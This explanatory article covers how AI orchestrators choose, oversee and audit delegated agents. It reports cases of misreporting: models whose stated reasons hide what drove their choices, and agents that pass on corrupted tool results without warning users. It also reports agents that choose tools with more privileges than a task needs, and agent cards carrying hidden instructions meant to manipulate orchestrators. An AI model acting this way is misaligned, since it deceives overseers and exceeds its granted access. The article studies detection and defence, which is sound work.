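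Instructions hidden in a card can't manipulate the fixed rules, because the rules don't use a language model. The judge is needed to assess whether an unusual claim is deceptive in context, which the rules can't do. It has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can only cause a wrong verdict. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues let each company decide how to combine the verdicts and what to do with suspicious cards.

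Two people independently labelled the 310 cards from the search of public domains and agreed on 300 of them. After discussing the other ten, they classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card contained text meant to influence how orchestrators rank agents. The annotators judged only the text, so "benign" doesn't mean they verified the agent's abilities.

The 310 cards are a limited test of detection because so few of them are bad, so Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built two more benchmarks. The first contains 60 benign cards from the real collection and ten altered versions of each, one for every type of attack in their taxonomy, for a total of 660 cards. The second contains 260 manipulated cards that a language model generated from scratch. It has no benign cards, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

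They tried nine language models as the judge, and the table gives the results for five. "Caught" is the share of untrustworthy cards that the judge detected (recall), and "false alarms" is the share of benign cards it flagged.

| Judge | Altered real cards: caught / false alarms | Cards as found online: caught / false alarms | Generated cards: caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% / 1.7% | 89.3% / 5.0% | 92.3% |
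| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% / 5.0% | 96.4% / 25.9% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% / 15.0% | 100% / 45.7% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% / 0.0% | 82.1% / 0.7% | 70.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% / 5.0% | 96.4% / 14.9% | 25.8% |

With the same instructions, detection on the generated cards ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% depending on the judge. A judge also has to avoid flagging honest agents. On the cards found online, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every bad one but flagged nearly half of the honest agents.

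The benchmarks also use different scoring rules, which helps explain Mistral Nemo's odd results. A judge that calls a malicious card suspicious gets credit on the cards found online, but not on the altered and generated ones. An approver that holds back every card judged malicious or suspicious might therefore catch more than the reported 97.0%.

An agent that falsely claims, in plain and modest language, to be good at matching invoices may well pass all three of SECCARD's layers. SECCARD also doesn't check whether an agent behaves as its card describes once it has the job. The check has to run before the orchestrator reads the card, because reading a manipulated card can bias how the orchestrator compares agents. An approver that acts after the choice can still block the manipulative agent, but it can't undo the card's effect on how the others were rated.

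### Why most alarms could be false

Even when a judge catches 97.0% of manipulated cards with 1.7% false alarms, whether its alarms are usually right depends on how many of the cards are manipulated.

Suppose 1 card in 100 is manipulated, and the overseer screens 10,000 cards. It catches 97 of the 100 manipulated cards and wrongly flags 1.7% of the other 9,900, or about 168. It therefore flags about 265 cards, of which 97, or about 37%, are manipulated.

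The estimate is also uncertain, because the false-alarm rate comes from one mistake on 60 benign cards, and the true rate could be several percent. On cards found online, the same judge wrongly flagged 5.0% of the 282 benign cards and caught 89.3% of the untrustworthy ones. At those rates, still assuming 1 manipulated card in 100, the overseer would raise about 89 correct alarms and 495 false ones per 10,000 cards, so only about 15% of its alarms would be right.

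The share of bad cards is also uncertain. Of the 310 real cards, 28 (about 9%) were suspicious or malicious, and at that rate 64.1% of the judge's alarms were correct. If only clearly malicious cards count as bad, the rate was 1 in 310.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If the orchestrator has five good candidates, dropping an honest one does little harm, although the provider loses business and may never find out why. If an alarm permanently bans an agent, or if the flagged agent is the only one that can do the job, a 37% chance that the alarm is right is far too low. A sensible use of the alarm is to trigger a closer look, such as a trial or a question to the provider. Having a person examine all 265 flagged cards would still be much less work than having them read 10,000.

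A pass is more informative than an alarm. In the first calculation, about 9,735 cards pass and only three are manipulated, so the risk that a card is manipulated falls from 1% to about 0.03%. This assumes that attackers don't test their cards against the same judge first, but they probably would if many companies used it.

### Poor choices among honest candidates

Even if every card is honest, an orchestrator may choose badly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Microsoft, studied this in a simulated market. Each customer had an agent that searched for a restaurant or contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for one of their offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

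A customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The score for a purchase was *V* × *F* − *P*, where *V* is the value to the customer of a complete match, *F* is 1 for a complete match and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. With *V* at $40, a complete match for $18 scored 22, and an $18 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted scored −18.

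When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. In a separate experiment with an ordinary search, longer lists of results led to worse purchases. Going from three results to 100 reduced the total score by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't choose any better.

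The agents also strongly favoured whichever business made an offer first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the smallest gap, for GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, was 60% against 13.3%, or 4.5-fold. If an orchestrator favours the first bid for the invoice job in the same way, the agent that answers fastest is likely to get the suppliers' bank details.

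Accepting the first offer does no harm if the others are no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that accepting the first offer contributed to the poor results with long lists, because an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive an unsuitable offer early. But they did not test this explanation directly.

The order of the search results mattered much less. With three identical businesses on the list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. But a small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the last one 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

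Blankenstein and colleagues found that order had stronger effects when models chose among software tools. They assembled ten groups of five tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Each of seven models chose a tool for every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once.

The study's bias score for *K* equivalent tools is ½ Σ|*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|, where *P*ᵢ is the share of requests that went to tool *i*. With five tools, the score is 0 if each gets 20% of the requests and 0.8 if one gets them all. The same formula gives the score for bias towards positions in the list. Tool bias ranged from 0.249 to 0.370 across the models. With five tools, a model would score 0.37 if it gave 57% of requests to one tool and divided the rest evenly. Position bias ranged from 0.168 to 0.504, and tended to be strongest when the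 model did not clearly favour any one tool.

Model size may partly explain the difference from the marketplace results. GPT-4.1 mini had a strong order bias when choosing tools, while the full GPT-4.1 had little when choosing businesses, and Blankenstein and colleagues found that larger models were generally less biased. But the tasks also differed. All of these models are at least a year old, so a company should test its own orchestrator before assuming it has either bias.

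The wording of tool descriptions also had a large effect. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description resembled the request. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, about a third of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices moved to a different tool. Even so, the seven features they measured explained less than 40% of the variation in popularity.

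Some of the rest may come from training. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model on text that repeatedly mentioned one tool, and that tool's share of requests rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A widely discussed agent could have a similar advantage that no reader of its card would notice.

These tools were interchangeable by design, so no choice was wrong. But the experiment shows that models often choose for reasons unrelated to merit, which does harm when the candidates differ in quality. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini, DeepSeek and the largest Qwen model mostly favoured the same tools, so an overseer may share the orchestrator's preferences even if their models come from different companies.

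### What an overseer could do about order and wording

An overseer can test whether list order affects the orchestrator's choice by reordering the candidates and asking it to choose again. With three candidates, three rotations put each one first once. If the same candidate wins every time, its position didn't determine the choice. If the first candidate listed always wins, the orchestrator is choosing by position, and the overseer should ask it to use a firmer basis, such as past error rates.

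Reshuffling doesn't address wording, because a polished description is still polished in any position. The overseer could instead extract the same facts about every candidate, such as how many invoices it has handled, how many mistakes it made and what it charges, and leave out names and promotional language. If the orchestrator chooses differently when given only these facts, the original description probably had too much influence on its choice. Neither study tested this approach, and the facts would still need checking.

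A bidding deadline like the Contract Net's would help keep orchestrators from taking the first offer they receive. An approver could refuse any assignment where the orchestrator accepted an offer before the deadline. Because some models handled 100 options badly, the approver could also require a shortlist, although whoever draws it up would then have much of the power to choose.

Blankenstein and colleagues tested a more radical solution, in which a small model identifies the tools that can handle a request and the software then picks one at random. In a test with 1,000 requests, 99.6% of the tools the small model selected were suitable, and it found 88.6% of all the suitable ones. The method made GPT-4.1 mini's choices much more even.

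Picking at random makes sense only if the remaining candidates are about equally good. In the invoice job, all three agents claim they can do the work, so filtering by description and then picking at random would give the outside agent a one-in-three chance of getting the job. The filter should instead be the trust threshold for the task. The specialist might be the only agent that passes for making payments, while several might pass for translating letters, where a mistake does little harm. Choosing at random among those would also give a new agent the chance to build a record.

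## Recording and explaining why an agent was chosen

An auditor who examines the invoice job a day later can see every payment but may be unable to find out why the outside agent got the work. The orchestrator compared three candidates, but unless its software stored the comparison, there is no record of the two it rejected. A decision record is the stored account of an assignment decision. It covers the task, the candidates, the evidence, the weights, the choice and the permissions granted.

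Suppose the orchestrator scores candidates with a fixed formula, and its software saves this record before the outside agent receives any access.

| Field | Entry for the invoice job | Questions an overseer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task as stated | Match 10,000 invoices against orders and deliveries, then pay the undisputed ones; payments are hard to reverse | Did the orchestrator understand the job? Should one agent do both parts? |
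| Candidates | General-purpose agent, payments specialist and outside agent, in that order, each with its exact version | Was a better agent available? Could the order have affected the choice? |
| Evidence | General-purpose agent: no past payments. Specialist: 40,000 past payments, 20 of them wrong. Outside agent: its own agent card | What did the orchestrator know, and who supplied the information? |
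| Weights | Fit with the job 70%, price 20%, past results 10% | Do these priorities suit the task? |
| Result | Outside agent 0.785, specialist 0.720, general-purpose agent 0.530 | Does the choice follow from the evidence and the weights? How close was it? |
| Permissions granted | Ledger, bank details, payments up to a limit, subcontracting | Did the job require all this access? |

The scores combine three ratings between 0 and 1, with cheaper agents rating higher on price. The outside agent has 0.95 for fit, 0.6 for price and 0 for past results, while the specialist has 0.8, 0.3 and 1. An overseer that recalculated the scores would find that about 85% of the outside agent's score (0.665 of 0.785) came from a description written by its provider. It could also try other weights and find that moving six percentage points from fit to past results makes the specialist win, by 0.732 to 0.728.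 An approver would have good reason to hold back an assignment that depends on such a small difference.

The task field should describe the stakes as well as the instruction. The task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list include how severe a failure would be, how hard the result is to check, and whether anyone can undo the effects. If the orchestrator had recorded the job only as "reconcile the ledger", a reviewer wouldn't know that it included releasing money.

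The record needs each candidate's dated model version as well as its name, because a provider may replace the model behind a name without notice, as Blankenstein and colleagues discovered. If the provider doesn't publish dated versions, the record needs at least the time of the call.

The permissions field should include any narrower set of permissions that the orchestrator considered and rejected. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether agents choose tools with more privileges than a task needs, and found this to be widespread among mainstream language models. It also examined agents that switch to a more powerful tool after a temporary failure. If the outside agent asked for payment authority because its payment list failed to upload once, the record should include that reason too.

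All of this assumes the orchestrator uses a formula. A language model that reads three agent cards and picks one agent has no scoring weights to store. Its software can save the instructions, the cards and the answer, but not how the model reached that answer.

### How Topaz chooses a model

*Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (Okamoto, Erol and Riedl, 2026) proposes Topaz, a router that uses explicit arithmetic to assign each part of a job to a language model and logs the numbers behind each choice. In the paper's example, Topaz chooses among five models for each of six customer-support tasks, including searching a knowledge base, diagnosing technical faults and calculating refunds.

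Topaz works as follows.

1. A language model reads descriptions of ten public benchmarks and divides each one's weight among eight skills. A benchmark of function calling, for example, counts as 70% tool use, 15% logical reasoning and 15% instruction following.
2. Topaz divides each model's benchmark score by the best score among the five models. The model's rating for a skill is a weighted average of these results, in which the benchmarks that test the skill most count most.
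3. The language model also divides each task among the eight skills. It estimates how complex the task is, how much quality matters, and how much text the task will involve, since providers charge by the amount of text.
4. Topaz calculates how well each model's skills match the task, then weighs the match against the cost.

The match score is Σ *R*ₛ × min(1, *C*ₛ/(*kR*ₛ)), where *R*ₛ is the share of the task that depends on skill *s*, *C*ₛ is the model's rating for that skill multiplied by 0.2, and *k* is the task's complexity. A model gets full credit for meeting a requirement and no extra credit for exceeding it. Okamoto and colleagues included the factor of 0.2, which they chose by hand, because without it most models would get full marks on most tasks.

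The knowledge-base search is 40% tool use, 30% instruction following and 30% summarisation, with a complexity of 0.5. The required level for tool use is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Claude Opus 4.5's rating of 0.988 scales to 0.1976, so it gets 98.8% of the credit for tool use. It meets the other two requirements in full, for a match score of 0.4 × 0.988 + 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.995. Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.981 and Mistral Small 3.1, a much cheaper model, scores 0.818.

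Topaz can then choose in two ways. The multi-objective method treats each task separately and picks the model with the highest value of *q*(1 − *c*) × match − *c*(1 − *q*) × cost. The value of *q* reflects how much quality matters for this task, and *c* is the user's cost weight for the whole workflow. Cost runs from 0 for the cheapest model to 1 for the most expensive. (A small minimum value keeps either side of the formula from vanishing completely.)

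For the knowledge-base search, *q* is 0.55. The cost values in the case study are 1 for Claude, 0.154 for Gemini and 0 for Mistral, which gives these scores.

| Cost weight (*c*) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Small 3.1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | 0.540 | 0.450 | Claude |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.235 | 0.225 | Gemini |
| 0.95 | −0.400 | −0.039 | 0.022 | Mistral |

Claude ranks first only when the cost weight is below about 0.02. Gemini ranks first from there to about 0.56, and Mistral above that. A developer who sets the weight to 0.6 instead of 0.5 would get Mistral instead of Gemini, with a noticeably lower match score. Without a record of the selection, the developer might never learn why the searches got worse.

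A trace also lets other people check the arithmetic, which in this case doesn't match the listed prices. Okamoto and colleagues list Claude's price as $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $25 per million of output, and Gemini's as $2 and $12. At those prices, their formula gives Gemini a cost of about 0.47, not 0.154. Gemini's score at a cost weight of 0.5 would then be 0.165, and Mistral would get the job. Tripling Claude's price reproduces the 0.154, so the case study probably used a different price from the one in the paper.

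The other method takes a budget for the whole workflow and uses dynamic programming to find the combination of models with the highest total of *q* × match within that budget. It works through the tasks in order and keeps the best result for each amount of money left. With $50 per 1,000 runs, it assigns four tasks to Gemini and two to Mistral. With $100, the only change is that it assigns technical diagnosis to Claude, which raises that task's match score from 0.709 to 0.711. The price problem appears here too, because at the listed prices the combination with Claude would cost about $48.50 and fit within the smaller budget.

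### From the trace to an explanation

Topaz prompts a language model to turn its log into a three- or four-sentence explanation that a developer can understand, without formulas or raw numbers. The explanation can cover one assignment, which helps a developer investigate a particular failure, or the whole workflow, which is more useful for finding patterns. A developer who is unhappy with the result can raise *q* for similar future tasks.

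Okamoto and colleagues argue that these explanations reflect the real decision because they are based on the actual scores. But one of their examples is partly wrong. With the cost weight at 0, the explanation attributes the choice of Claude for diagnosis and search to its "superior logical reasoning and tool-use capabilities". Gemini has the higher rating for logical reasoning, 0.988 against 0.966, and the search task doesn't require logical reasoning. Claude was chosen for both tasks because of tool use alone. The log, as the paper describes it, stores each model's total match score but not how much each skill contributed, so the language model may have had to guess the reasons.

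The only evidence for Topaz is this case study. Okamoto and colleagues didn't test whether the chosen models did the work better, or whether developers who read the explanations found more mistakes. They leave monitoring the models' output to future work.

An interpretable router can also use only the traits that someone has profiled. None of the eight skills covers whether an agent will keep bank details private. In the invoice job, Topaz could therefore choose the outside agent and produce a clear trace that omits the main risk.

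A skill that is rarely needed but essential can also count for almost nothing. Suppose spotting duplicate bills makes up 5% of the invoice job, and the job's complexity is 0.8. The required level is 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04, which any model with an unscaled rating of at least 0.2 would meet. The lowest rating for any skill among the five models is 0.433, so all of them would get full credit for spotting duplicates, whether they catch nearly every one or miss most of them.

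### Three things people call transparency

Topaz's log is a trace. It contains the rule and numbers that produced the choice, so anyone who has it can repeat the calculation. A stated reason is a model's own account of why it chose something. A disclosure is a notice to the people affected that a system has made a choice for them.

A company can provide any of these without the others. The invoice company could tell its suppliers that an outside agent now handles their bank details without knowing why the orchestrator picked that agent. It could also keep a complete trace and never tell suppliers about it. If it asks the orchestrator for a reason, it will get a fluent answer that may be false.

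### Why a stated reason may not be the real cause

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), this text is a faithful explanation only if its steps affect the conclusion and the reasoning is complete enough to predict what the model will do. A step explains very little if someone can change it freely without changing the answer.

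Experiments often find that the reasoning fails this standard. In one common design, researchers add a hint about the answer to a question and check whether the model reports using it. Reasoning models reported using a hint less than 20% of the time in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that changed their answers when researchers reordered the options, then gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the order. Similarly, an orchestrator that favours whichever agent bids first could attribute its choice to that agent's "relevant experience".

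The most natural-sounding explanation for a choice can also be wrong. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) examined how models choose tools from a long list. It measured how much attention they gave to each tool's description, meaning how strongly their internal calculations drew on that part of the text. When a model chose the wrong tool, it had attended most to the correct one 80% of the time, against 21% by chance. Moving or repeating the correct tool's description fixed at most 23% of the failures, while adjusting the model's internal processing at the point of decision fixed 59% to 91%. An orchestrator that says it overlooked the right specialist might therefore be giving a false account of its mistake. The experiments that adjusted attention used fairly small models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so larger orchestrators may fail differently.

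A model's reasoning can also include doubts that its report to the user leaves out. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the results that 14 models received from web searches, code and sub-agents. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the corrupted results for every type of tool, and 68.0% for web search. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts about a result, or even the correct answer, but they still passed on the corrupted content and rarely warned the user. An auditor that reads only an orchestrator's final summary could therefore miss doubts recorded in the orchestrator's reasoning.

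Stated reasons can still be useful evidence. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research that found that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, and that reasoning models tend to be more faithful than others. An incriminating reason is also better evidence than an innocent one. An overseer should take it seriously if the orchestrator writes that it chose the outside agent because of instructions in the card, but those instructions may have influenced the choice even if the reasoning doesn't mention them.

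An overseer can test whether an orchestrator's stated reason for a choice is the real one. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be more consistent with themselves, describes a method in which researchers alter the factor that a model cited as decisive and check whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. Suppose the orchestrator gives low price as its reason for picking the outside agent. The overseer could run the choice 20 times at the original price and 20 times at double the price, since a model's answers vary. If the outside agent is picked 18 times at the original price and 17 at the higher one, price had little effect on the choice. The overseer could then rewrite the card in plain language at the original price. If the agent is now picked only five times, the wording probably mattered much more than the orchestrator's explanation implied.

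### What ChatGPT users learned about automatic switching

Disclosure of which model wrote an answer became a public dispute in 2025, after OpenAI put a router in ChatGPT. When GPT-5 launched that August, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described it as "a single auto-switching system", which could answer quickly or send a question to a slower reasoning model. Paying users could still choose a model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI soon added more manual options and that users could see which model had written an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button.

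In September OpenAI began testing a router with a different purpose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). It decided separately for each message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". But it did not notify them when it switched, according to The Decoder. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that many paying users were furious that the system was moving them away from the model they had picked.

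Disclosure on request is weak because users must first suspect that something has changed. Even then, the promised answer identifies the model but not what triggered the switch. A visible thinking trace wasn't a reliable sign of a switch either. According to an OpenAI help page for the later GPT-5.5, when its fast model, Instant, passed a request to the reasoning model, the trace might not appear if the reasoning was brief.

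Over the next year, OpenAI mostly removed automatic switching instead of explaining it better. On 11 December 2025, it stopped automatically switching users of the free and Go plans to the reasoning model, "to maximize choice", according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost, and both reasons could be true. In March 2026, OpenAI moved the setting for paying users into a configuration menu, and on 14 September it retired this kind of switching for the Plus and Pro plans. The September entry adds that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes".

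Other automatic switches remain. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro move to GPT-5.6 Thinking. Business workspaces can still let ChatGPT decide when to think for longer. These rules are public, so users can find out in advance when they apply, but the page doesn't mention notifying users when a safety switch happens.

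Sometimes the user's employer sets the rule. OpenAI has let administrators of Enterprise workspaces redirect automatic reasoning requests to a smaller model, so an employee trying to explain a poor answer would need to know the administrator's choice as well as the router's. By contrast, Anthropic switches to its Opus model when its safety classifiers block a request only if the user has already opted in, and it charges for that response separately at Opus rates.

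Telling people every time they are switched to a stricter model for safety could upset someone who is already distressed, or help others learn how to avoid that model. Neither risk applies to the invoice company. Its finance director should be told before the orchestrator sends the suppliers' bank details to an outside firm, while there is still time to object.

### What a full record can expose

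A decision record detailed enough for an auditor could become a security problem. The record of the invoice job might contain suppliers' names, negotiated prices and copies of the files that the orchestrator used to compare candidates. It might also contain the losing agents' bids, which could help the winner in its next bid. Tomašev and colleagues warn that tasks requiring a lot of sensitive background create more opportunities for private information to leak, and these are often the tasks where a company most needs a record.

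Automatic redaction helps, but it can miss sensitive information. When Codex users share a read-only copy of a conversation, OpenAI leaves out the tool calls and removes text that matches known patterns for secrets such as passwords. OpenAI still tells users in its release notes to review the copy first, because sensitive file paths, code changes or images may remain.

The company could store less in the record. The permissions field can state that the agent received "bank details for 1,200 suppliers" without listing any of them. For an agent card or a contract, the record can hold a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document. The document itself stays in a restricted archive. But a plain hash does not hide a bank account number well, because an attacker can hash every possible number until one matches.

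If too much is removed from the record, an auditor can't properly check the decision. The auditor needs the task as stated to tell whether the orchestrator misunderstood the job, and details of the losing candidates to tell whether a better agent was available. A reasonable compromise is to give the approver and the auditor the full comparison, the finance department a summary, and each bidder only the part about itself. Even a complete record covers only the decision, so the company still needs separate proof that the chosen agent did the work.

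## Checking that the work followed the assignment, and who answers for it

Suppose an approver refuses to let the outside agent pay suppliers, and the company's software stores the refusal in the decision record. The payments could still go out, because the software that resumes the job may never check for the refusal. Or suppose the approver lets the agent make 9,400 payments, but the software loses track of half of them and suppliers start complaining a month later. An auditor who read only the decision record would find nothing wrong in either case.

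### Whether a yes or a no takes effect

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, divide the problem into two obligations. "Refusal safety" requires that a refused action never take effect, even briefly, so making a refused payment to a supplier and then recalling the money counts as a breach. "Bounded authorization completeness" requires the system to finish every approved action within a fixed number of steps, as long as the action remains possible and its conditions still hold.

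An auditor has to measure both how many forbidden effects a system prevents and how many approved actions it completes. In one test, a system that refused everything prevented all 100 forbidden effects but completed none of the 100 approved actions, while a system that executed everything did the reverse.

A decision to approve or refuse an action can fail to take effect at any of three layers. The model has to request the approved action. The harness, the software that carries out the model's requests, has to run it, often after a pause. The workflow, a fixed sequence of steps around the agent, has to send approvals and refusals down different paths. Deng and colleagues tested the model layer in a simulated online shop with GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. They judged results by changes in the shop's records, not by the agents' reports.

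| Layer | What they tested | Approved work left undone | Refused work carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 cases for each of three models, each run once with approval and once with refusal | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Harness | CrewAI, a framework for building agents, resuming after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Workflow | 59 public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool | Not measured | 4 of 59 |

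The models never carried out a refused action, although zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7% for each model. They failed mostly by forgetting. One cancelled the first of two approved orders, then asked for permission to cancel the second, although it already had that permission. In another case, the model stopped because it found a price difference, which a customer might well want to hear about before going ahead.

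The harness failures were much larger, and no model caused them. CrewAI stored the approvals correctly but didn't put some of the approved steps back on its schedule. After Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling code, it completed all 672. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in one reply, but lost neither when they arrived separately.

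Harnesses also acted on approvals that no longer applied. In a simulated bank, an approver allowed a transfer on condition that the account kept a minimum reserve. Another payment then used up the reserve, and the Agno framework made the transfer anyway in all four trials with each model. It also carried out transfers after the approver had withdrawn approval, because it processed the old approval before reading the new message.

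Three of the four public workflows sent a customer reply, queued a video or published a post without checking whether approval had been given. The fourth followed its rejection path and then wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four contained an approval step, so a check that looked only for that step would have passed them.

Deng and colleagues chose cases because they were likely to go wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often approvals fail in ordinary use. They also simulated a human approver, but an AI approver's verdict would pass through the same kinds of software. A company could run the same paired test on its own system by submitting one assignment twice, approving it once and refusing it once, and comparing what happens in the ledger.

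### Following one task from assignment to result

Such a comparison is difficult if the approval is in one log, the agent's identity in another and the payments in a third. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a system that ties them together with one task identifier. The identifier links the sender's authority to delegate, the program assigned to the work, any approval required and the evidence of the result. A message that only asks another agent a question doesn't create a task, so an auditor can tell conversation from delegation.

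The program that takes a task receives a lease, a time-limited record that it owns the work. Owning a task doesn't by itself authorise any action. Before a protected action, the system is supposed to check the lease, the permitted tools and the exact details that someone approved. If the delivery address on an approved report changes, the old approval no longer covers the report.

Hong compared parts of AZOWL with an application built on LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, in 28 runs with invented data. Neither made any deliveries after an approved address changed, and both rejected handoffs from agents without the authority to delegate, so the experiment gives no reason to think AZOWL is safer. AZOWL supplied more of the controls as shared services, while the LangGraph application needed its own code for them.

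In one of the tests, a simulated service completed a delivery, and the researcher stopped the worker program before it received confirmation. When a restarted worker could look up the original operation by its identifier, it found the receipt and didn't deliver again. When it couldn't, it stopped and left the matter for manual reconciliation. A payment agent should do the same to avoid paying twice, because the money may have moved even if no confirmation arrived.

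There is very little evidence from real deployment. Every protected action in the paired tests went to a mock service, with one run per system in each condition. Outside the laboratory, Hong reports two successful readings of an inventory of eight assets, both on the same computer, and traced one of the readings from submission to receipt. Two intermediate versions of the software had failed at this task. The assigned program had no tool for creating tickets in the company's system, so nobody has yet shown the full chain working for an action that changes anything.

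Hong also points out that the configuration records show which model the company requested. Establishing which model actually answered requires separate evidence.

### Whether the promised model did the work

A provider can save money by advertising one model and running a cheaper one, such as a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. If the orchestrator chose an agent because of the model behind it, either substitution undermines that choice.

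Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to detect whether a provider has substituted a different model. Asking the model what it is works badly, because a provider can instruct it to give another name. Classifiers trained to tell the original models' text from that of quantized copies were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of outputs did better with large models. But when only 20% of the answers came from a quantized copy, it detected the substitution about as rarely as it would raise a false alarm.

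Log probabilities, the likelihoods a model gives to each word fragment, reveal much more. They can expose even a quantized copy, but only if the auditor has a trusted copy of the model to compare with and the provider publishes the log probabilities. Many providers don't publish them, and auditors have no trusted copy of proprietary models.

Resellers are especially worth checking. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 model endpoints at three unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. Eleven failed a test of the model's identity, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. These services don't document where they get their answers, so the results are weak evidence about official providers. A failed identity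 test doesn't prove fraud, and a pass applies only to the period of the test.

A cheaper test relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. A model asked to pick a number will favour some numbers over others, and which ones it favours differs from model to model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five such questions, which ask for a choice among options such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each question from a trusted source and 50 from the suspected provider, then compares the distributions.

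Suppose the genuine model picks the number 7 in 600 of its 1,000 answers, and the suspect picks it in 20 of 50. If both were the same model, a gap at least this large would occur about 0.5% of the time (*p* = 0.005, chi-squared test).

The method then combines the *p*-values from all five questions by averaging tan[π(½ − *p*)] and converting the average back into a single *p*-value. This gives great weight to a question that separates the models clearly. If one question had *p* = 0.005 and the other four were uninformative, with *p* = 0.5 each, the combined value would be about 0.025, below the usual 5% limit. A plain average of the five would be 0.401, well above it.

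Miao and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 recent models. They examined accuracy and cost more closely for four of them, where the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit. In simulations where half the requests went to a substitute, its estimate of that share was typically off by about six percentage points. But with the false-alarm rate limited to 5%, a company that audited an honest provider every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year, so it should repeat the test before accusing the provider.

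The test can also fail the right model because of how a provider runs it. Adding an instruction to answer directly, or in a particular format, made the genuine DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of the time. This is a serious problem when the test is used to audit agents, because an agent normally gives its model extra instructions. The test is therefore better suited to a company that rents a bare model through a reseller than to one that hires a finished agent, such as the outside agent in the invoice job.

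A provider could also cheat by recognising the test. Requests to pick a colour look nothing like invoices, so the provider could send the test requests to the genuine model and the invoices to a cheap one. Miao and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

Trusted hardware avoids this problem. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that can prove to an outsider which program and model it is running. In tests by Cai and colleagues on one small model, it reduced total output by about 3% under heavy load and 15% when handling a single request. Tomašev and colleagues propose extending this check to the agent's whole program, which the client would verify before sending any sensitive data. The invoice company would benefit mainly from being able to check before it sends data, but the outside firm would have to agree to install the hardware and submit to the check.

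### When the assigned agent hires another

The assigned agent may also have passed work on to another agent. Suppose the orchestrator (A) gives the invoices to the payments specialist (B), and 2,000 of them come with scanned, badly handwritten delivery notes. The specialist hires a scanning agent (C) to read the quantities.

If the company ran all three agents, it could read the scanning agent's logs. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, in which one organisation controls every agent in the system. They distinguish it from federated governance, where several organisations share agreed rules, and from open environments without a central authority. If the scanning agent belongs to another firm, the company can inspect it only with that firm's permission.

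For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues propose attestations, which are signed statements by one agent about what another agent did.

1. The specialist monitors the scanning agent and checks its results.
2. It writes a short report naming the completed subtask, a quality score and the resources used.
3. It signs the report cryptographically, so it can't later deny having written it.
4. It includes the report in its next status update to the orchestrator. When it delivers the finished job, it also hands over all the attestations from further down the chain.
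5. The orchestrator checks the specialist's own work, then checks whether the specialist properly verified the scanning agent's.

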